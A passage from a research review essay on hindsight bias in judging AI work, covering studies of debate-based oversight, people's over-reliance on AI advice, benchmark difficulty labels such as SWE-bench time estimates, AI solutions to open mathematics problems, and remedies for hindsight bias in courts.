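| COVID-19, sceptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| Science and technology | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

The advantage of debate was statistically significant for judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 but not for the sceptics. The large improvement in the science and technology debates was also significant, although it left judges only a little better than chance. Because they began below 50%, some of the improvement might have occurred if they had guessed again. The percentages fit groups of about 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, so the difference of 9 points in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

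In the science and technology study, the adviser in a consultancy again defended each answer equally often, so the result doesn't show whether debate is better than hearing from a model that defends the answer it believes. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten that arrangement with human judges and a modern model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a fairer comparison because it doesn't force the adviser to defend false answers, but it is mainly about producing training signals for AI systems rather than helping people. In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues with AI judges, debate did better than open consultancy on questions the model had got wrong and worse on questions it had got right.

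### Losing the option of "I don't know"

In the experiments described so far, people usually had to choose between two answers or say how likely each was. A real reviewer can also say she doesn't know, which may prompt her employer to ask someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice changes how often people give that answer.

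The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person was asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no access to the AI and 6% when they could ask it for advice. In a near-exact repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

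Later experiments offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing. The table shows the last two experiments.

| Advice and payment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
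| Always shown, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Always shown, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Having money at stake made people with AI advice a little more careful, but they still answered nearly every question. When the advice always appeared, they lost an average of about 39 cents over the six questions, while people without AI lost about 4 cents. People with AI gave more answers than people without it but fewer correct ones, so the advice also replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

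One of the earlier experiments also measured how confident people were in their answers. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, although the people with AI were right only about a third as often.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this was not sensible reliance on a good tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that. Many of them had probably found AI systems reliable on factual questions, and stronger models often got all but the hardest of these film questions right. Judging their decision to trust the AI by how it turned out comes close to outcome bias. The experiments show how much an available answer changes people's behaviour, but not how much of that change was unreasonable. Repeating them with advice that is right 75% or 95% of the time would help measure that.

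### Experts who formed their own view first

The people in these experiments mostly knew little about the questions, but in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate beside them. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

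In their final estimates, the experts gave their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. On those weights alone, an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would move to about 29%. That would take the expert across 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA test, and the study counted a judgment as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold.

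In 38 of 560 judgments, or about 7%, an expert moved from the right side of that threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, a correct AI estimate led an expert to correct a mistake. So accepting the AI's advice about the threshold did slightly more harm than good, even though it improved the estimates overall. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

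Averaging two independent estimates often improves accuracy, so giving the AI nearly half the weight is not necessarily a mistake. More worryingly, experts could not completely ignore poor AI estimates, although these had less effect than good ones. Some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. The experts did not judge the images a second time without AI, so we don't know how often they would have changed their minds anyway.

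Time pressure increased the weight experts gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. It did not make the harmful reversals more common, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. A reviewer's own earlier judgment therefore seems to offer some protection, though less when the reviewer is rushed.

AI suggestions have a similar effect when people sort or label text, and this can distort evaluations of the AI. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts' labels matched a language model's 44% of the time when they worked alone and 72% when they could see its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found the same tendency among 410 people labelling subjective material. The suggestions made them more confident but not faster. Grading the model against these labels raised its score for some categories by as much as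 0.56 on a 0-to-1 scale. A company that asks people to approve a model's labels and then counts those labels as independent human judgments could greatly overestimate the model's accuracy.

### The missing experiment

These studies all examine whether people accept an AI's answer, not how many people would have found it without AI, how original it was, or how risky it had seemed to rely on the AI beforehand. No published experiment appears to have shown an AI's answer to some evaluators, hidden it from others, and compared the two groups' ratings of difficulty, originality or prior risk. The claim that hindsight bias affects reviews of AI answers therefore rests on experiments with other kinds of answers and outcomes.

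Three studies come close to testing how seeing an AI's solution affects people's view of the problem. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), some participants used AI for their first tasks and others did not, and all of them later rated how difficult the tasks had been. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) asked people who had received AI answers to rate later rounds that they completed alone. Both studies concern people's experience of their own work, not their view of a problem that an AI had solved. *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026) had students either solve algorithm problems or evaluate AI solutions to them, then compared their later exam performance. The same setup would have been well suited to testing how the students viewed the problems.

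Other studies deal with hindsight or outcomes but do not measure hindsight bias in ratings of AI answers. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested whether AI advice changes people's susceptibility to outcome bias and three other biases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, with or without information about what an AI system had found. All the jurors knew that the patient had died, so the experiment had no foresight group. The analysts in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) rated chatbot answers themselves before reading other evaluators' ratings, as a precaution against hindsight bias.

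There are reasons to expect hindsight bias here. Fischhoff's participants raised their estimates for false endings as well as true ones, so a reviewer who accepts a wrong AI answer may also come to think the problem was easy. Marcoccia and colleagues compare the high confidence they found in the film experiments with earlier evidence that people who search the internet overrate how well they can explain things, perhaps because they confuse outside knowledge with their own. A reviewer who made the same mistake with an AI's answer could easily believe she would have found it herself.

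But the effect could also be weaker than in the older experiments, or even reversed, because someone impressed by an AI system may assume that any problem it solved was difficult. The answers to the anagrams and trivia questions in those experiments did not come from a machine with a reputation for solving hard problems.

A small change to the experiment with the 48 questions would test this. Half of the participants would see the AI's answer to each question before estimating what share of people could answer it without AI, and the other half would estimate first. The researchers could compare both sets of estimates with the success rate of a larger group working without AI. To find out whether the source of the answer matters, they could tell some participants that a human expert had written it. If the effect is as large as the average in the later meta-analysis of hindsight bias (d = 0.39),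 an experiment with about 100 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

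## Do known answers distort benchmark difficulty ratings and AI milestones?

Until researchers run such an experiment, related evidence comes from people who rate the difficulty of questions for their job, often with the answers in front of them. Exam setters do this to decide the passing score. The makers of AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, do it to help others interpret scores. If knowing the answers makes tasks look easier than they are, some candidates who should pass exams will fail, and AI systems will get too little credit for what they solve.

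### Exam setters and the answer key

Many medical schools set pass marks with a method that William Angoff described in 1971. Each member of a panel imagines candidates who are barely good enough to pass and estimates, for every question, what percentage of them would answer correctly. The average of these estimates becomes the pass mark. Panels usually receive the answer key, so if knowing the answers makes questions seem easier, it would raise the pass mark.

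In *Is an Angoff Standard an Indication of Minimal Competence of Examinees*, Verheggen, Muijtjens and colleagues asked 13 trainee psychiatrists to estimate what share of borderline students would get each exam question right. The trainees judged two sets of 60 questions, six months apart, from a psychiatry exam for fifth-year medical students. They had no answer key and also had to answer the questions themselves. When they knew the answer, they expected about 55% of borderline students to get the question right on average, compared with about 45% when they didn't, a difference of 9.34 percentage points (p < 0.001).

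That is close to the overestimates in Tullis and Feder's trivia experiment, but it is harder to interpret. A question that a trainee psychiatrist can't answer is probably harder for students too, so the trainees may have been right to give it a lower estimate. Verheggen and colleagues didn't adjust for how hard each question really was. The trainees' estimates also differed by much more than 9 points. For questions they could answer, one trainee expected about 24% of borderline students to succeed and another expected about 72%.

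Margolis, Mee and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Content Knowledge on Angoff‐Style Standard Setting Judgments*, partly addressed this objection with two studies of medical licensing exams. In one, experts answered each question before judging it. Those who answered correctly gave significantly different judgments, even after the researchers allowed for how difficult the question seemed and how strict each expert was. In the other, giving experts the correct answers made no difference to their judgments.

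Already knowing an answer and having to look it up in the key may affect difficulty ratings differently. An expert has often known the answer for years and may no longer remember finding it difficult, an effect called the curse of knowledge. A judge who had to look it up has just been reminded that it isn't obvious.

In a third study, seeing the answers made written-answer questions look harder. Sam, Millar and colleagues (2022), in *Standard setting Very Short Answer Questions*, asked trained educators to set pass marks for two 50-question tests based on the same patient descriptions. One test offered five possible answers to each question, and the other required candidates to write their own. Half of the educators could see the correct answers. This hardly affected the multiple-choice pass mark, which was 60.65% with the answers and 60.90% without. For the written test, educators who saw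 the answers set a pass mark 13.75 percentage points lower (p = 0.014).

Sam and colleagues think the answers helped educators appreciate how much harder it is to produce an answer than to pick one from a list. This is plausible, because a candidate who guesses among five options will be right a fifth of the time but will almost never guess a written answer correctly. An educator who reads only the patient's description may think several answers would be accepted, while the key shows exactly what the candidate has to write. If this explanation is right, the educators with the answers were probably more accurate, though only candidates' actual scores could confirm it.

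The mixed results make sense if seeing the answer affects judges in two opposing ways. It can make a question feel easier, but it can also reveal what answering the question requires. Both effects would be small in a multiple-choice test, where the correct answer is already on the page and the key only identifies it. In a written test, both can be large, and which is stronger may depend on whether the answer is more or less obscure than the judge expected.

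Verheggen and colleagues feared that judges who had the answer key would reason backwards from it and underestimate the questions' difficulty. Neither of the later experiments that supplied answers found this. Verheggen and colleagues recommended choosing judges who could answer every question. This would make a panel more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because judges gave their highest estimates for the questions they could answer.

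The effect on exam pass marks would be modest even if the key raised a panel's estimates by the full 9.34 points on every question it couldn't answer. If those were 30% of the questions, the pass mark would rise by about 3 points. The exam studies therefore give only weak support to the idea that a task looks easier to professionals who are given the answer.

### Time labels for programming tasks

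Programming benchmarks resemble the written test because models have to write a fix, not choose one from a list. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, contains 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects. AI companies used it widely until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped evaluating models on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark had become increasingly contaminated, meaning that its solutions had appeared in the data used to train AI models. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but progress there was also fast. It reported that the best models went from solving 23.3% of the new benchmark's public tasks to 80.3% in eight months.

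SWE-bench Verified is still useful as a case study because its difficulty labels came from people who had studied the tasks closely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 software developers reviewed the tasks, with three developers to each. They checked whether the tasks were fair and estimated how long each would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code.

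The developers could almost certainly see the fix when they estimated how long each task would take. The question about time came last, after a section on whether the tests would accept every correct solution, and OpenAI told developers in its instructions that they could go back to "see the issue and patches". A patch is a change to the code, and each SWE-bench task has two, one containing the original programmers' fix and the other containing the tests that check it.

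The developers estimated that 39% of the tasks would take less than 15 minutes, another 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three tasks would take more than four hours. Epoch AI found that these estimates corresponded well to the length of the fix, and that fixes in the quickest category changed an average of five lines. Shorter fixes may really take less time, but the same pattern would appear if developers had judged the time needed to find a fix by its length.

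METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared some of the labels with the time people took to do the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes seven timed attempts on six of the tasks and concludes that the labels understated the difficulty of the easier tasks.

Hindsight bias would produce this result, but six tasks is a very small sample, and there are other explanations. People often underestimate how long work will take even when they don't know the solution. The labels were also estimates for an engineer who had already spent hours with the code, and METR's testers may have known it less well. Estimates from developers who had read only the bug report would help separate these causes.

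Errors in these labels also affect METR's estimates of AI ability. METR summarises an AI system's ability as a "time horizon", the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. To calculate time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, METR replaced each time category with the geometric mean of its limits, so 15 minutes to an hour became 30 minutes, and one to four hours became two hours.

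If every label were too short by the same factor, every time horizon would be too short by that factor, and the rate of progress would look the same. But if only the easy tasks have labels that are too short, weaker models' horizons are underestimated most, because those models can solve only easy tasks. In an invented example, an early model has a true horizon of 20 minutes and a model released two years later has a horizon of two hours, which is a sixfold increase, or a doubling about every nine months. If the labels on short tasks are four times too low, the early model's horizon will appear to be five minutes, and the same progress will look like a 24-fold increase, or a doubling about every five months. METR expected a distortion in this direction. Hindsight can therefore make individual AI achievements look smaller and overall progress look faster than it was.

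Even perfectly accurate human times would be an uneven guide to how difficult tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Beyond that, difficulty rose steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. As in the Bayes' rule example earlier, an AI's success is little evidence of how hard a task is for people when people and AI struggle with different things.

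*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from AI results instead of asking annotators to guess them. The method estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then converts that difficulty into minutes or hours using METR's tasks, which already have human times. No one has to estimate a time while looking at the fix. But the conversion will be poor wherever difficulty for humans and difficulty for AI diverge, as they did in the range that Nguyen and Fithian identified. The method also can't give reliable estimates for tasks that no model has solved, which matter most for spotting the next advance.

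### Rating problems before anyone solves them

Open problems in mathematics offer a better test. Experts can rate a problem's importance or difficulty before anyone knows the solution, then compare that rating with their view after it is solved. AI systems have solved enough of these problems in 2026 to make the comparison possible.

Epoch AI maintains two sets of open problems. One, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has 50 problems that working mathematicians proposed and an editorial board of three mathematicians reviewed. Each problem comes with a computer program that can check a proposed solution. Epoch assigned the problems in advance to four tiers, which its *About FrontierMath* describes.

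| Tier | Who would care about a solution |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | Specialists; the problem is at least 10 years old and at least two independent teams have worked on it |
| Solid Result | Researchers in the subfield, where a strong mathematician would be happy to produce such work regularly |
| Major Advance | The typical mathematician in a broad area such as number theory |
| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any area, as a candidate for one of the best results of the year |

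These tiers measure significance, which often goes with difficulty but is not the same thing. When Epoch was unsure, it chose the lower tier, because it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after someone had solved it. That is prudent, but it makes the tiers less useful for detecting hindsight bias. If a problem deserved a higher tier than it received, and knowing the solution then made it seem less significant, the later opinion would match the original tier and nobody would notice the change.

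The mathematician Will Brian contributed a conjecture from a 2019 paper he wrote with Paul Larson. They had failed to settle it then and in several later attempts. Brian placed it in the lowest tier and predicted that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialist journal and fairly likely to lead to new questions. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two AI enthusiasts, then got OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro to solve it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian planned to publish the solution, possibly with further work prompted by the AI's ideas, which matched his forecast.

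So Brian, who knew the problem best, doesn't appear to have thought less of it once it was solved, even though three other AI models could also solve it at least some of the time. But this is only one case, and he had reasons to value his own problem. A plan to publish is also a much coarser measure than a difficulty rating would have been.

Epoch AI did lower its own opinion of some problems. On July 31, 2026, it removed a problem about hypergraphs (generalised networks) because "in hindsight" it was not notable enough for even the lowest tier. This was probably Brian's problem, though the announcement doesn't name him. In March, Epoch had removed another problem after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable on its own. That problem's page describes an AI-generated solution. Epoch's other removals in 2026 were for different reasons, such as faulty checking programs.

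Hindsight bias could easily explain this pattern, since solved problems seem to have been more likely than unsolved ones to lose their standing. But Epoch may have had good reasons. If the problem removed in July was Brian's, it was a conjecture from 2019, so it was less than ten years old and failed the published requirement for the lowest tier, whatever anyone thought of the solution. A solution can also show that a question was less interesting than it seemed. Epoch could have tested for hindsight bias by asking mathematicians to rate every problem again without knowing which ones AI had solved.

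Soon after OpenAI announced a batch of mathematical results in August 2026, a comment in the newsletter Understanding AI said that AI had solved three of the 50 problems, mostly the less interesting ones. That count is already out of date. By September 16, Epoch AI had seen several problems solved by people who directed an AI closely and would probably not have succeeded without it. Epoch gave these problems a new label, "human + AI", and suggests counting them as AI solutions when an analysis has to credit either the human or the AI.

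### The Erdős problems

Epoch's other set draws on the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, which number well over a thousand. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician on Epoch's editorial board, catalogues them on a website. In August 2026, he picked the unsolved ones he thought most interesting and difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the resulting list in *FrontierMath Erdős*. It has 68 conjectures, about a tenth of the problems still open at the time. A conjecture qualified only if a solution by a human would have been worth a paper in a high-level journal.

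An AI system gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In the first evaluation, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) described AI breakthroughs at this level as "real but still fairly uncommon", and Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of similar quality. By October 29, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI released earlier that month.

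Bloom chose the list in advance, so nobody can dismiss the 17 as easy problems that an AI company picked after the fact. But in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* on the first set, he wrote that he might have to adjust the difficulty of some problems "with hindsight" if their solutions turned out to be simpler than expected. He noted that a surprisingly elegant and simple proof has often shown mathematicians that they had misjudged a problem's difficulty.

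That would be an error if many specialists had tried the problem and missed the simple solution, because its simplicity would then show only that it is easy to follow. It would probably not be an error if the solution uses a standard technique that any specialist would have tried, since that is good evidence that few had tried the problem at all.

A conjecture that Erdős and Vera Sós made in 1962 illustrates the difference. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them, and trees, which are connected graphs without loops. The conjecture is that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines must contain every tree with *k* points, provided that *n* is at least *k*. GPT-6 Astra proved it by counting the same thing in two ways:

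1. Put the *n* points in every possible order, and for each order count how many of the later points have a line to the first one. If the graph has *m* lines, the total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, where the exclamation mark means multiplying together all whole numbers up to that one.
2. Suppose that some tree with *k* points does not appear in the graph. An argument by induction then shows that the total can be at most (*k* − 2)*n*!.
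3. So 2*m*(*n* − 1)! is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Dividing both by 2(*n* − 1)! shows that *m* is at most (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A graph with more lines than this must therefore contain the tree.

Mathematicians had searched for a proof for more than 60 years and proved many special cases, and one specialist's survey had called the conjecture one of the most tantalising in its field. Yet Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof surprisingly short and elegant, and someone who reads this outline might think that a good student could have found it. The three-line fix was also short, but it took a month of searching.

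Epoch ran GPT-6 Astra on the problems several more times, often with larger budgets, and it solved five of them at least once. The results roughly measure how hard each solution was for the AI to find.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cheapest success | How Adamczewski and Bloom describe the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 | Elementary |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 | Elementary and reasonably short |
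| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 | Based on linear algebra |
| 548 (Erdős and Sós) | 1 of 3 | $363 | Surprisingly short and elegant |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | The most difficult of the five |

The model found the short proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture in only one of three attempts, while it solved problem 74 every time. The attempts were few and their budgets varied, so the two problems may not differ in difficulty. Still, the results suggest that a proof can be easy to read but hard to find, even for the system that found it.

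### Judgments that have to wait for the solution

Daniel Litt, another member of Epoch's editorial board, takes a more favourable view of hindsight. In the same commentary, he writes that what the benchmark reveals about AI is "much more easily understood in retrospect". Some of its problems require improving on an existing record. An AI could do that with a new idea, or just by applying known methods with more computing power, and no one can tell which until they see the solution.

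Bloom and Litt mostly address different questions, much like obviousness and novelty in patent law. Bloom's remark is about difficulty, while Litt wants to know whether a solution contains a new idea, which a mathematician can find out only by reading the solution. A proof that combines two known techniques may contain little that is new and still have been hard to find.

Novelty can be hard to judge even with the solution at hand. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones. They had only begun to study the five solutions when they published. Quick opinions about the novelty of an AI's proof may therefore be wrong for reasons other than hindsight bias.

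### Hard problems or neglected ones?

Much of the dispute over AI's mathematical achievements has been about how hard people had tried to solve the problems beforehand. Dan Romik, a member of Epoch's editorial board, calls the fact that a problem is still open a "strong, honest signal" of its difficulty. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in early 2026 that this often isn't true of Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, he thinks their difficulty varies by several orders of magnitude and many of the easier ones never received serious attention. An AI that solves a problem open for 50 years may therefore have solved one that nobody had seriously attempted.

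Some problems thought to be open had already been solved. At Christmas 2025, Barreto announced that an AI had solved Erdős problem 333. Within hours, another user of Bloom's website found that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) also describes a project in which Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

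The claim that "nobody had really tried" to solve a problem can be checked, unlike "I would have found it". Checking is useful because the claim is tempting to make about any problem once the solution looks easy. The evidence includes published partial results, failed attempts and Erdős's prizes, which all date from before the AI's solution. The prizes are a kind of forecast, because Erdős offered more money for problems he considered more important or difficult, from $10 to several thousand dollars.

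This evidence supports Tao's explanation for many of the early successes but contradicts it for some later ones. Adamczewski and Bloom say many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and required only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. But they name three others, including the unit distance conjecture, that were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers. Tao also estimated that the AI tools of early 2026 could solve only 1 to 2% of the open Erdős problems with minimal help. That may have been right for those tools, but less than ten months later, a quarter of the problems on Bloom's much harder list had solutions.

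Knowing an answer doesn't always make experts think less of it. The unit distance conjecture, from 1946, concerns how many pairs among a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly the same distance apart. Mathematicians generally believed it until an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026. Fields medalist Timothy Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper, he would have recommended it to a leading mathematics journal "without any hesitation". Jacob Tsimerman called the construction intimidating. Both had read the full solution. The counterexample draws on a distant branch of mathematics, and readers who have to struggle through a proof feel little of the ease that misled people in the anagram experiment.

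Reactions to OpenAI's October release were similar. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) counts results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model. About 63% of the results were full solutions, so the model completely solved about 6% of the problems it tried. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of comments from the following days, Tim Santens said he had thought of one result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques in two solutions and still called them deeply creative.

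Sauer's comment is interesting because one might expect people who recognise the parts of a solution to find the whole more obvious. But these mathematicians chose to respond, within days, to results that had astonished their profession. Surprise may have protected them from hindsight bias for a while, and their opinions could change as the proofs become familiar. No one asked them to rate the problems beforehand, so there would be no earlier ratings to compare those later opinions with.

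### Problems that mathematicians had already solved

The First Proof project avoids some of the uncertainty about neglected problems. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved with short, unpublished proofs. Every problem therefore has a solution, and an AI can't have copied it. The project also gives some idea of each problem's difficulty, because an expert has already had to find a proof.

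In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, seven of which received at least one passing solution. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions double-blind, with two or three referees for each. They assessed novelty and writing quality as well as correctness.

Hindsight could still bias judgements in two places. The contributors chose their problems after solving them, so they may have misjudged how hard others would find them, as an exam setter might. But they may remember their own false starts, which would give them an advantage over an exam setter who only receives the answers. The referees judged novelty with a solution in front of them. Hiding the author's identity can prevent prejudice for or against AI, but not hindsight bias. To measure hindsight bias, the organisers could ask some referees, before they read a solution, to describe the ideas they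 think it would need.

### Counting how often people discuss a problem

How often mathematicians have written about a problem is a simple measure of its importance that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the solution. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The most famous of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

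These problems are not forgotten, so Tao's warning about the Erdős collection doesn't explain the surge. But mentions are an imperfect measure of difficulty, because mathematicians may often cite a problem that many other results depend on, even if few of them try to solve it. The count could also be misleading if it includes papers that mention a problem only because an AI has just solved it, so the safest ranking would use only mentions from before the first announcement.

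Another ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), orders problems by importance using pairwise comparisons made by language models. It keeps a problem's original rank after a solution appears, so the rank can't fall just because the problem now looks easy. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release included solutions to 90 of the 500. But the current edition has the same date as the release, so the ranks are free of hindsight only if the models made their comparisons before the release.

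Such counts can also test experts' predictions. Romik had predicted that for at least a year, AI breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and consist mainly of counterexamples and other rare mathematical objects. Leech and colleagues found that only 21% of the October results were counterexamples. Among the 300 most discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Romik's prediction about counterexamples was wrong, and we know this only because he published it. Without that record, he or anyone else might now remember having expected general proofs all along, much as Fischhoff and Beyth's students misremembered their predictions about Nixon's trips.

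## Which remedies have worked in courts and other expert settings?

Jurors, judges and expert witnesses rarely have a published forecast like Romik's to rely on. They usually learn of an accident or invention after the fact, so lawyers and psychologists have looked for ways to improve the judgment of people who already know the outcome.

A good test of a remedy needs a foresight group, a hindsight group, and a third group that gets both the outcome and the remedy. Some of the most encouraging results come from studies without a foresight group. These studies can show that a remedy lowers people's estimates, but not whether it brings them closer to what people would have said without knowing the outcome.

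### Warnings

Simple warnings about hindsight bias made no significant difference in Mandel's patent experiments or in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood case. Gordon's (2014) master's thesis, *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, reviews the remedies and reports that five others also fail: explaining the bias in detail, paying people for accuracy, telling them they will be held accountable, giving them feedback on earlier judgments and letting them deliberate in groups.

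However, the content of a warning may matter. Clarkson, Emby and Watt (2002), in *Debiasing the Outcome Effect*, studied how people judge an auditor accused of negligence. A plain warning that defined hindsight bias and mentioned that researchers had found it in jurors had only a weak effect. Stronger instructions worked significantly better, whether they stressed that using the outcome was bad reasoning or that the decision was serious. One strong version listed things the auditor could not have known, such as a deepening recession, and called it "certainly inappropriate and unfair" to use them.

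The strong version told jurors which facts to set aside and why. This fits Diamond and Casper's finding, in *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, that mock jurors in a price-fixing case followed instructions more often when given an explanation for them. But Clarkson and colleagues measured how people rated the auditor's judgment, so the instructions may have reduced outcome bias rather than hindsight bias. People can decide to stop blaming an auditor for bad luck once they are convinced it is unfair, but it is harder for them to decide to find a bankruptcy surprising.

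In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) tested 52 first-year psychology students and 49 psychologists and psychiatrists who worked with offenders. Everyone read half a page about a man who had killed his mother. Some also learned that he committed a violent offence after his release, and some of these were told to ignore that fact because nobody could have known it when he was released. The study included the necessary foresight group, who were not told about the later offence. All participants then rated, from 0 to 100, his risk of reoffending at the time of his release.

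| | No outcome | Told that he reoffended | Told, with an instruction to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 78 | 64 |
| Experts | 45 | 50 | 45 |

The instruction seems to have removed most of the students' bias, but each group had fewer than 25 members. The 95% interval for the remaining bias runs from about 7 points below the foresight group to 18 points above it. The experts showed no significant bias to begin with, though their results are also compatible with a rise of up to 20 points.

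Another reason for caution is that some students in the middle column may have deliberately used the striking fact they were given about the man, since nobody had told them to disregard it. If so, the instruction corrected a misunderstanding about the task. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found evidence that such misunderstandings matter. When they asked people for a foresight judgment after a hindsight one, the estimates fell, although the participants still knew the outcome. Clear questions are therefore worth asking, but they leave some bias in place, since the estimates of Fischhoff's participants rose even though they knew they were supposed to ignore the ending.

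### A warning before the facts

Most experimenters gave their warnings after participants had read the case. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, suspected that this was too late and put the warning first. He recruited 132 people online and gave each person one of two short cases. In one, a speaker at a political rally urged the crowd to "use any means necessary", and supporters killed two congressmen the next day. In the other, a student pranked his roommate with a fake gun, and the roommate's grandfather had a heart attack. Half of the participants first read a warning that people tend to overestimate how likely an event was when they know it happened, and an instruction to try to read the facts as if they did not know the outcome.

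The average estimate of how likely the behaviour was to lead to injury was 56.0% without the warning and 41.9% with it (p = 0.007). The difference was significant at the usual 5% level for the prank (p = 0.018) but not for the rally (p = 0.073).

Conklin calls the warning highly effective at reducing hindsight bias, but he had no foresight group, whose members would have given estimates without knowing the outcome. If such a group would have said 42%, the warning removed the bias. If it would have said 30%, the warning removed about half, and if it would have said 55%, the warning replaced a tiny error with a much larger one in the other direction. The warning told people that estimates like theirs tend to be too high, so even someone with no bias might have lowered theirs. Conklin also didn't give anyone the same warning after the facts, so the experiment can't show that the timing made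 the difference.

In three experiments, York (2008), in *Examining moderators of the hindsight bias*, tested the effect of telling mock jurors to relate the case to themselves. The instructions made jurors less likely to find the defendant negligent in general, but did not reduce the effect of knowing the outcome. Ingriselli (2015), in *Mitigating Jurors’ Racial Biases*, studied racial bias and found that instructions given before the evidence led to lower judgments of guilt than instructions given after it. That supports Conklin's idea about timing, though lower judgments of guilt are not necessarily less biased.

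Lawyers can also repeat the message throughout a trial. Stallard and Worthington (1998), in *Reducing the Hindsight Bias Utilizing Attorney Closing Arguments*, built a remedy into the defence's closing argument. Pitera (2006), a jury consultant, reports that significantly fewer mock jurors found negligence when the defence cautioned them about hindsight, repeatedly directed their attention to the time before the accident, pointed out what nobody could have foreseen and offered a plausible alternative outcome. But these steps also make for a better defence, which might have persuaded jurors even if they had no bias to correct.

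### Considering other outcomes

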